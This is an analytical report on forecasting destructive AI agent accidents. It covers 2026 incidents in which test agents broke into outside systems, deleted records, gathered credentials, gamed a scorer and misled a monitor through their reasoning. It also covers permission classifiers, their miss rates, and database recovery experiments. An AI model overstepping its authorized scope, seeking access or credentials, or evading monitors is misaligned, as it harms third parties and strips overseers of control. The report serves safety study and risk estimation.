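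The share of errors that are severe can rise even if no error gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model makes 1,000 destructive errors, 10 of them severe, and that better training removes 900 of the minor ones. There are still 10 severe errors, but they now make up 10 percent of the total instead of 1 percent. A forecaster who applied the old share of 1 percent to the new total of 100 would predict one severe error instead of 10.

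Greater capability might also produce new kinds of severe errors. A more capable agent can find a spare credential or a way around an obstacle where a weaker one would stop. It can work for many hours, so one overstep can build on another before anyone looks. People also give it harder and more consequential tasks because it has done well on easier ones.

### Agents that left their scope in 2026

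Several disclosures from 2026 let us examine these mechanisms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July, and attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems in three incidents, and it later found a fourth. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during the institute's own tests.

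In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

| Case | Test conditions | Out-of-scope actions | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Reduced safeguards; internet access supposedly off | Agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers | Copies of limited private data; an outage inside OpenAI |
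| Anthropic, four incidents | Cyber safeguards off; internet access on by mistake | Seven runs reached real outside systems | Copies of user data; deleted records at one company |
| AISI, July | Cyber safeguards off; internet access on by design | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | None found |
| AISI, Astra simulation | Cyber safeguards off; all targets simulated | An unrequested attack in 29.2% of Astra's runs | None possible |

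In the three real cases, the agents were taking security tests that required them to attack a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The testers had weakened the safeguards to see the most a model could do, so the agents lacked protections that customers' agents have. Their assigned task also already involved breaking into computers.

In most of these events, agents exceeded their scope rather than deleting anything. But in one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user account at a real company, and on 4 July heavy activity by OpenAI's agents took down an internal service.

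Most of the events also count as overeager actions, since the agents exceeded their authority to finish the assigned task. Opus 4.7 also made a wrong-target error when it mistook a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name. The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might help the group. This comes close to the pursuit of power, which is outside the scope of a forecast of accidents.

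### Access that a weaker agent would miss

Models differed widely in how often they took unsanctioned actions in the AISI runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the five other models in none of their combined 44. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The most capable agents achieved what they did partly through persistence. In the most serious of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 decided about 70 actions into its run to publish a harmful software package, and it succeeded after about 1,400. A weaker agent would probably have failed at one of the obstacles in between. But agents' willingness to use access they happen to find is older and more widespread. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found by chance, and some of the small open models in Kaya and colleagues'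 experiment did much the same.

Ability makes a large overstep possible, but training seems to strongly influence how often it happens. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack that required little skill, to measure willingness alone. None of the eight ordinary models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks carried it out in 38 percent of runs.

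The results for Astra are harder to reconcile. In OpenAI's test, Astra kept to its authorized target far better than Sol, but AISI found Astra worse. The Next Web's figures are for completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate could reflect greater skill, greater willingness or both. Whatever the reason, estimating damage requires counting completed attacks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI for leaving such independent findings out of its launch announcement, although the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes them. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

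### Long runs and late discovery

Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching old transcripts and did not discover the fourth, from January, until August. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July.

Agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging notes through a shared internal service since May. OpenAI says an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the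 shared notes between 7 and 13 July.

Late discovery matters most when damage builds up in steps. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, too fast for any realistic review to catch. When an intrusion spreads over several days, people have many chances to stop it if somebody is watching.

An agent also becomes less likely to obey limits on its scope as a run gets longer. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a message that limited the agent to the systems named in its task. The agent stopped in 90 percent of replays when it read the message immediately before acting, but in only 40 percent when it took three more turns in between. All the replays began in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, so an agent given the same message at the start might behave better.

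A capable agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and an Anthropic monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions flagged only about 1 percent of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half. In cases like this, greater capability raises *m*, the share of dangerous actions that the checks miss.

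### Hard tasks without a way out

Companies test their best models on the hardest problems, and some of those problems may have no solution. OpenAI's agents were working through 898 tasks, including 198 that its models had never solved. These unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the total, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their shared notes during the incident.

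The agents' break-in did not improve their score, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they had obtained the answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined their behavior for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt's summary says that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI explains that they did so to guard against a possible further check of their method.

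In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to quit did not work, so the agent looked for other permitted routes to the target. When those failed, it explored further and entered a stranger's machine. It tried to quit seven more times during the run. A working quit command might have prevented the incident.

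Impossible tasks don't fully explain why agents overstepped. In some runs, AISI had mistakenly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but other agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed.

These cases support the idea that harder work leads to larger oversteps. They provide little evidence about more consequential work, because nobody had put the agents in charge of anything valuable. The same persistence in an agent that manages a hospital's records or a company's payments could do much more harm, but that is an inference from how the agents behaved in security tests.

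### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Long and difficult tasks may also make an agent's errors less predictable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They generally ran a model at least 30 times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

**error = bias² + variance**

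Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one, so it measures mistakes the model repeats. Variance is how much the results differ from run to run. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes have no consistent direction.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of open models on exam questions, programming problems and questions about safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. On the same task, longer attempts were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although both scored about equally well, so task difficulty can't be the only reason for the increase.

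Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. With increasing size, inconsistency accounted for a smaller share of the remaining error on easy questions, but its share stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They conclude that advanced systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehavior, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

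In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that this technical definition has little to do with what most people mean by incoherence, and that mixing the two misleads readers. He also argues that no result from the experiments could have justified conclusions about future alignment problems.

The first objection matters for a forecast because error-incoherence is a ratio, the share of error that comes from variance. If a small model has an error of 40, of which 10 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 10, of which 5 is variance, incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 percent while variance falls by half. A higher ratio therefore does not imply more accidents. The scores also don't measure damage, since failing a unit test harms no one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

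The division between accidents and consistent errors is doubtful. In the Opus 4.7 incident, Anthropic found that the model mistook the same real company for the fictional target in all four runs of the test, so the error was both accidental and consistent. Repeated mistakes may also cause more severe incidents than scattered ones, because losses from one shared mistake can count as a single incident and are more likely to add up to a catastrophe.

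Hägele and colleagues identify a real difficulty with inconsistent errors. Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by their number, so ten answers leave about a tenth of it. An agent usually can't do this with actions, because an action like deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

### When abler agents do less damage

Better judgment could instead make the remaining errors smaller, because a capable agent might check its target, ask before acting and repair what it breaks. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic tested whether agents would try to get past the limits of a simulated sandbox during ordinary programming and data work. Claude Opus 4.6 tried in 56 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 percent, but Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in the comparison, never tried.

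The pattern did not hold in simulated security tests that could be solved only by going out of scope. Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of those runs, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5 and 21 percent for the older Opus 4.6. The automated tester was trying to provoke such behavior, and the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the percentages.

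Checking helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion. One of Anthropic's research models spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, and wrongly decided that it was using a replica. When it later recognized its target as a real company, it stopped at once. That was partly luck, because in replays from that moment the same model backed away only about 5.5 percent of the time. Mythos 5.1 backed away most often, at about 14 percent, and most of the other models never did. The replays put each model in the middle of an attack that the research model had already begun, where stopping is harder than never starting.

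Opus 4.7 responded better to a clear sign about permission. In the original situation, it went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69 percent of replays. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and those interactions were mostly harmless reading. An explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. Hints that its surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5, but it mostly stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

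There is less evidence about repair. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Claude Code reversed most of the hidden damage once it could use their file system to see what had changed, but they did not test whether more capable models repair more. An agent also can't take back private data that it has already copied to a public site. OpenAI reports that some Sol agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face to a public site.

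### The effect on severity

Greater capability appears to have increased how far a single failure can reach. In the database accidents of 2025 and 2026, agents destroyed their own users' data, whereas the agents in these security tests entered the systems of organizations unrelated to the task. There is no comparable evidence that the typical loss has grown, and the known harm is still far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

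The small losses offer only modest reassurance, because much of what limited them had nothing to do with the agents. Fifteen outside machines installed the package that Mythos 5 published, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that deliberately open suspicious software in isolation. In the AISI case, a human reviewer refused the agent's harmful code. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances and depended on human vigilance. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to consider whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

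A forecaster should therefore not combine a new model's lower error rate with an old model's severity. Without evidence that training has removed severe errors as well as minor ones, it is more cautious to assume that the number of severe errors per session has stayed the same, and so to raise *s* as *a* falls. Agents that work unattended for many hours with an open network connection may need an even higher *s*.

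Greater ability should add little to the possible loss from an agent confined to one folder with no network access, as long as the confinement holds. But OpenAI had also meant to keep its agents off the internet, so the estimate of *s* should cover every system an agent could plausibly reach, including those its operator never meant to open to it.

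## Tracking how much agents may do without human approval

An agent that tries to delete a production database does no damage if somebody stops the deletion before it runs. Claude Code originally asked its users to approve most commands and file changes. Since August 2026, an action classifier has decided whether to allow them by default on individual and team plans. The change affects the miss rate *m* in the formula. It also affects exposure *E*, because people who no longer approve each step can let their agents do more.

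### The permission modes

Claude Code has six modes, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents.

| Mode | What runs without a question | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and running read-only commands | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder | Claude Code asks the user |
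| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, and file edits inside the working folder | The action classifier allows or blocks them |
| Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus actions the user approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass | Almost everything | A few questions and refusals remain |

Users can adjust the modes with rules. An allow rule lets matching commands run without approval, an ask rule requires approval, and a deny rule blocks matching commands in every mode, including bypass. Anthropic says the harness enforces these rules, not the model. A deny rule therefore still holds when the model ignores an instruction or loses it in compaction.

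One of the questions Claude Code still asks in bypass mode is whether to run a command that would delete the user's home folder or another critical location. An agent made this mistake when it tried to delete a file named "~", which is also shorthand for the home folder. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. Recent versions have a setting, whose name includes the words "even more dangerously", that turns off this question too.

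Users can also have Claude Code run commands in a sandbox, which blocks network access by default. However, the agent can retry a command outside the sandbox unless the user forbids this, and the retry can run without human approval if an allow rule covers it or bypass mode is on.

The PocketOS deletion happened in Cursor, but if the agent had sent the same request to Railway through Claude Code under its current rules, the outcome would have depended on the settings. In Manual mode, the user would have seen a network command containing a volume's identification number, and would have had to know which volume that was. A broad allow rule or bypass mode would have let the command run without asking the user, while a sandbox would have cut it off from the network. In auto mode, the classifier should have blocked it, because the default rules forbid deleting a stored resource that the agent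 did not create and the user did not name.

### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's own rules before it runs the classifier. But it suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because otherwise the commands most capable of doing damage would skip the classifier.

The classifier's first stage gives only a yes or no on whether to block an action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it says to block, a second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6 percent of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage reduced blocked ordinary calls to 0.4 percent but raised missed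 overeager actions to 17 percent, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted.

The 17 percent miss rate represents about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The figure also comes from an early version of the classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the current version runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

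The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for its action, and withholds tool output so that text planted in a file can't influence the decision. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Similarly, in the Mythos 5 incident, a monitor flagged far more actions once it no longer read the model's reasoning.

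Because tool output is withheld from the classifier, it can't determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that name in a listing or invented it. It also can't look up whether a volume belongs to staging or production. Wrong-target errors are therefore probably harder for it to catch than overeager actions, although Anthropic doesn't report separate miss rates. To fill one gap, Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it and passes the result to the classifier.

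Most misses happened because the classifier misjudged what the user had consented to, as in the "Clean up the PR" example. It may also treat approval of one action as consent to a similar one later in the session. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. A version that received no user messages had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

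The current documentation counts a user's consent only if the user names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't count unless the user also names the branch. Even this strict standard might not have saved the DataTalks.Club database. Terraform's destroy command is on the default list of blocked actions, but a block only returns the decision to the user, and Grigorev believed the command would remove only duplicates.

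Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. It rereads these limits from the transcript each time, so if compaction removes the message, both the classifier and the agent can lose the limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In unattended runs, where nobody is there to approve, Claude Code originally ended the run at this point, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

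### Automatic review in Cursor and Codex

Cursor's version, Auto-review, can open files before it decides whether to block an action. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, gives the example of a command that runs a Python script, which may be safe or dangerous depending on the script. Cursor has made Auto-review the default for new users. It blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 percent of chats involve at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak tested it on 6,122 labeled actions from Cursor's staff and on invented dangerous cases, but they don't report what share of dangerous actions it missed.

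OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called "Approve for me". According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), its reviewer can also read relevant files, and it receives the agent's messages, which Claude Code withholds from its reviewer. Reading files should help with commands like those in Wu and colleagues' tests, where the user requests a tool that secretly destroys a protected file, because a reviewer that receives only the request and the command has little reason to object. But a reviewer that reads the agent's messages may believe a mistaken explanation and approve the action. Anthropic's published comparison of its auto mode with the Codex reviewer covers planted instructions, so it doesn't show which design catches more accidents.

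### How practice has moved

People were already letting agents act without approval before automatic review became the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the increase may come from people gradually changing the settings to suit their preferences.

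The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop), compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The reasons for interrupting only partly fit that interpretation. The most common were to add technical context or a correction (32 percent) and to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent).

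The study also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude rated each call from the surrounding text. By its estimate, 80 percent came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73 percent had a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent were irreversible. The 73 percent figure is an upper limit, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 percent) than in the simplest ones (87 percent).

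At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that makes 200 calls will take 1.6 irreversible actions on average. Most will be harmless, since the category includes actions such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, so the rate may differ in other kinds of work.

By August, the manual prompts were providing little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of them. That rate doesn't prove users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent of the requests were safe. Other figures are harder to explain by the safety of the requests. Half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

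Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automatic review as an option users had to switch on. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow a week later. The current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. One exception is organizations set up to comply with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, whose sessions still start in Manual mode.

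### People compared with the classifier

To justify the change, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Once per session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5 percent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

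The published counts suggest that a person checking after the classifier would catch few of the commands it missed. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15 percent), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5 percent). Adding their review would have lowered the classifier's miss rate only from 11 percent to 10.4 percent. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the combined rate would have been 9.5 percent. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but people and the classifier seem to overlook some of the same commands.

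The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have read the prompts less closely than an engineer looking after her own company's database would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Using clearly dangerous commands also favors the classifier, because its known weakness is deciding whether a user consented rather than recognizing danger.

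The second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 is harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

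These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what the monitoring flags. In an invented example, each mode has 1,000 sessions, 10 of which involve serious harm. If the monitoring flags 160 manual sessions and 400 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3 and 2.5 percent, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode.

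Users also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because they contain more dangerous work. The tester study doesn't have this problem because people and the classifier judged the same commands, so it is better evidence that the classifier outperforms inattentive review, even though it comes from the company that sells the product.

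### Why an independent test found an 81 percent miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much worse result. Claude Code was given 128 maintenance requests, such as cleaning up old branches or canceling jobs. The user's aim was always clear, but the request could leave unclear which objects the agent should touch, how many, or how risky the change was. The agents made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81 percent of those that exceeded the user's authorization.

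Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unauthorized changes and missed 115. Ji and colleagues' miss rates imply that 51 of the 115 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier never reviews. For example, when the usual command-line tool was missing, agents edited the underlying files to get the same result. The classifier reviewed the other 64 changes and allowed them.

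File edits therefore explain only a small part of the gap between 81 and 17 percent. The classifier still missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized actions it reviewed. It also blocked 31.9 percent of the authorized actions, compared with 0.4 percent of ordinary calls in Anthropic's test. It seems to have had trouble telling authorized targets from unauthorized ones, which the test was meant to make difficult. If it were merely too lenient, it would not have blocked so many authorized actions.

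Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in workload and do not see their result as contradicting Anthropic's. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that somebody had recognized as going too far. The independent test used borderline cases, and it counted a missed edit to one extra file the same as a much larger missed overstep. According to Machine Heart, the miss rate was 94.4 percent for requests with the narrowest possible effect and 77.6 percent for those with the widest. The lower rate for the widest effects is somewhat reassuring about severe accidents, but auto mode still missed more than three-quarters of the unauthorized changes in that group.

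The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier's model and the information it receives, so an updated run might give a lower figure. The miss rate depends heavily on how many of the dangerous actions are obvious and how many are borderline, but the breakdown for real work, which a forecast would need, is missing.

### Does safer review lead users to grant more authority?

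Agents at Anthropic already have a lot of authority. Staff told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode, and the company describes three internal incidents that it prevented. In the largest, an agent in a long session tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialized chips. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing information, chose a role with full control of the cloud account. After an upload failed, a third agent tried to publish an internal report on a public site.

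Auto mode blocked all three actions, so they count as near misses. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much damage the mass deletion would have done. Nothing in its account suggests that the agent lacked the credentials to carry out the deletion, and if it had them, auto mode's classifier was what prevented it.

Users seem to let agents do more once the prompts disappear. Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions at once and has left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. He said only auto mode made this possible. Anthropic selected these customers to promote the product, so they may not be typical. Many of the old interruptions were also the prompts themselves, so working nine times longer between interruptions doesn't mean doing nine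 times as much work.

Auto mode removes another check by encouraging the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks.

Whether the change makes accidents more frequent depends on what each user did before. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks altogether. Auto mode gave those engineers a safeguard, but it may have removed one for people who used to read every command carefully. For a user who approved commands as readily as the paid testers did, the agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions for the same number to get through. This assumes the commands are as obvious as those in the study.

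None of these sources measures whether users also gave their agents broader credentials, which would matter more for the size of an accident. Some of the customers set their own limits. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health stops agents from messaging other people without approval.

People don't necessarily hold back when the stakes are high. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, including 65 who work on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these 65 reported approving actions without close review more often than the other developers did. Knowing about accidents didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who were aware of an incident or a worrying practice, 70 percent often approved at least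 one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions.

The answers are self-reported, and the 65 developers may have other safeguards that the survey did not capture. Even so, the answers give less reason to hope that miss rates will be lowest where an accident would be most severe.

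## Judging which agent actions can be undone

When a destructive action gets past every check, the loss depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Four questions help to estimate *u*, the unrecoverable share in the formula:

1. Does a record of the earlier state exist?
2. Can the agent reach that record and destroy it too?
3. How long does restoration take?
4. What harm occurs in the meantime?

DataTalks.Club recovered because AWS held a copy of the database that the agent could not reach. PocketOS recovered for the same reason, but its customers had to work without their bookings until then, so it did worse on the fourth question.

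*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets stricter conditions for calling an action exactly restorable. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. Both companies' deletions fail the second condition because recovery needed the hosting company's staff.

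The two researchers also labeled 536 tools that agents can call. They judged that 203 of them change something and that 115 of those (57 percent) can have irreversible effects. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8 percent of tool calls are irreversible, since agents may call the harmless tools far more often. The labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's suggestions, he agreed with 75 and chose a more serious class for 67. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who could undo the change and whether an outsider might have seen it.

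For the third question, engineers usually set two limits, which AWS's *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives* defines. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable delay before service returns. The recovery point objective is the longest acceptable time between the last recoverable copy and the failure, which limits how much recent work can be lost. PocketOS's three-month-old backup was poor by the second measure, however quickly the company could restore it.

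### What a mistake destroys in a database

Kaya and colleagues designed their database experiment to test whether the model, the safeguards or the database itself determines how much damage a mistake does. They registered their hypotheses and main measure before the experiment. In the test data, they marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a loss as permanent if a protected record was still missing or wrongly altered after they had tried the database's own recovery tools.

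In the first part, a script, not an AI model, made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or updating every row, in PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. The researchers varied the permissions and repeated the mistakes with and without a backup.

Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes that applied to PostgreSQL caused permanent loss. The figure was 18 of 21 for both MySQL and MariaDB, and 15 of 17 for SQLite. None of the four databases could undo a change after committing it, or making it final. With the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes, no mistake caused permanent loss on any of the four.

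That result shows that the documented procedures work, though under easy conditions. The researchers made each backup just before the mistake, so there was no later work to lose. Restoring the data also didn't always undo the mistake's other effects. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created remained after the restore.

Permissions were less reliable than backups. The researchers tested a least-privilege account, which can read and edit data but cannot drop tables or change their structure. It prevented every dropped table, but only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates. A filter for dangerous commands stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates, although the same people had written the filter and the mistakes in the same week. Neither safeguard stopped a staging cleanup that ran against production, because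 the account had permission to delete rows in both. Separate accounts for staging and production could prevent that error, but an owner without them needs a backup.

### What happened when agents made the mistakes

In the second part, agents worked on nine databases with no prepared backup. The table gives results for the four main models, with 432 trials for each database and type of account. "Original records" excludes trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

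| Database | Full access: any permanent loss | Full access: original records lost | Least privilege: any permanent loss | Least privilege: original records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
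| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | about 6% | No user accounts | No user accounts |

Agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 full-access trials on Cassandra, or 14 percent, which is close to the rate on MySQL. But Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the snapshots restored the records in all 62 trials. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, which was enough to reverse about three-quarters of its losses. The other seven databases had no built-in undo in this setup. In the formula, *u* for these losses was therefore 0 on Cassandra, about 0.25 on ClickHouse and 1 on the other seven, even though the same models did the same tasks.

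Those values apply when somebody notices the mistake at once, because the researchers began recovery seconds after replaying each one. On a real ClickHouse server, an owner who found a dropped table after ten minutes would be too late to use the built-in undo. Cassandra's snapshots cover only emptied or dropped tables, and its single permanent loss under least privilege came from an ordinary update.

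Least privilege worked best where it blocked the command that caused the damage. On Valkey, most losses came from commands that empty a whole section of the database, and the restricted account could not use them. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted account could not empty or drop a table but could still delete rows. In a task about freeing disk space, agents deleted rows instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. On those two databases and on OpenSearch, the restriction mainly protected the backup copy, so the loss of original records barely changed.

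Some of the remaining loss was not accidental. On PostgreSQL, 11 of the 21 full-access trials that lost original records involved an instruction the researchers had planted in a support note. A forecaster estimating an accident rate should exclude such trials.

When a system refuses an agent's command, the agent may also look for more authority. Agents found and used an administrator's credential in 24 of 4,032 least-privilege trials, and two of those trials ended in permanent loss. In the 288 trials of the task designed to test this behavior, no agent found the credential, but in 127 the agent tried to log in under guessed names such as "admin". The databases refused every attempt. An operator who leaves a default administrator password in place would not have that protection.

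The experiment is more useful for explaining recovery than for predicting how often commercial agents will cause losses. All six models were small, and rates of permanent loss varied about as much between the main models, from 3.0 to 16.8 percent, as between the databases. More than half of the full-access losses involved only the backup copy. The researchers also cleared MySQL's log of changes before each trial, but a real server might be able to rebuild some data from that log.

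The statistics are uncertain too, because the 432 trials repeated 12 basic tasks. Kaya and colleagues added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after they saw the first results. They also disclosed that they develop a database tool. These limitations make small differences between databases unreliable, but they don't change how the recovery features work.

### Delayed deletion and backups out of reach

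On 1 May, a week after the PocketOS accident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that a program's request to delete a volume now takes effect only after 48 hours. This is soft deletion, in which the data disappears from view but remains recoverable for a set period. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting backups too.

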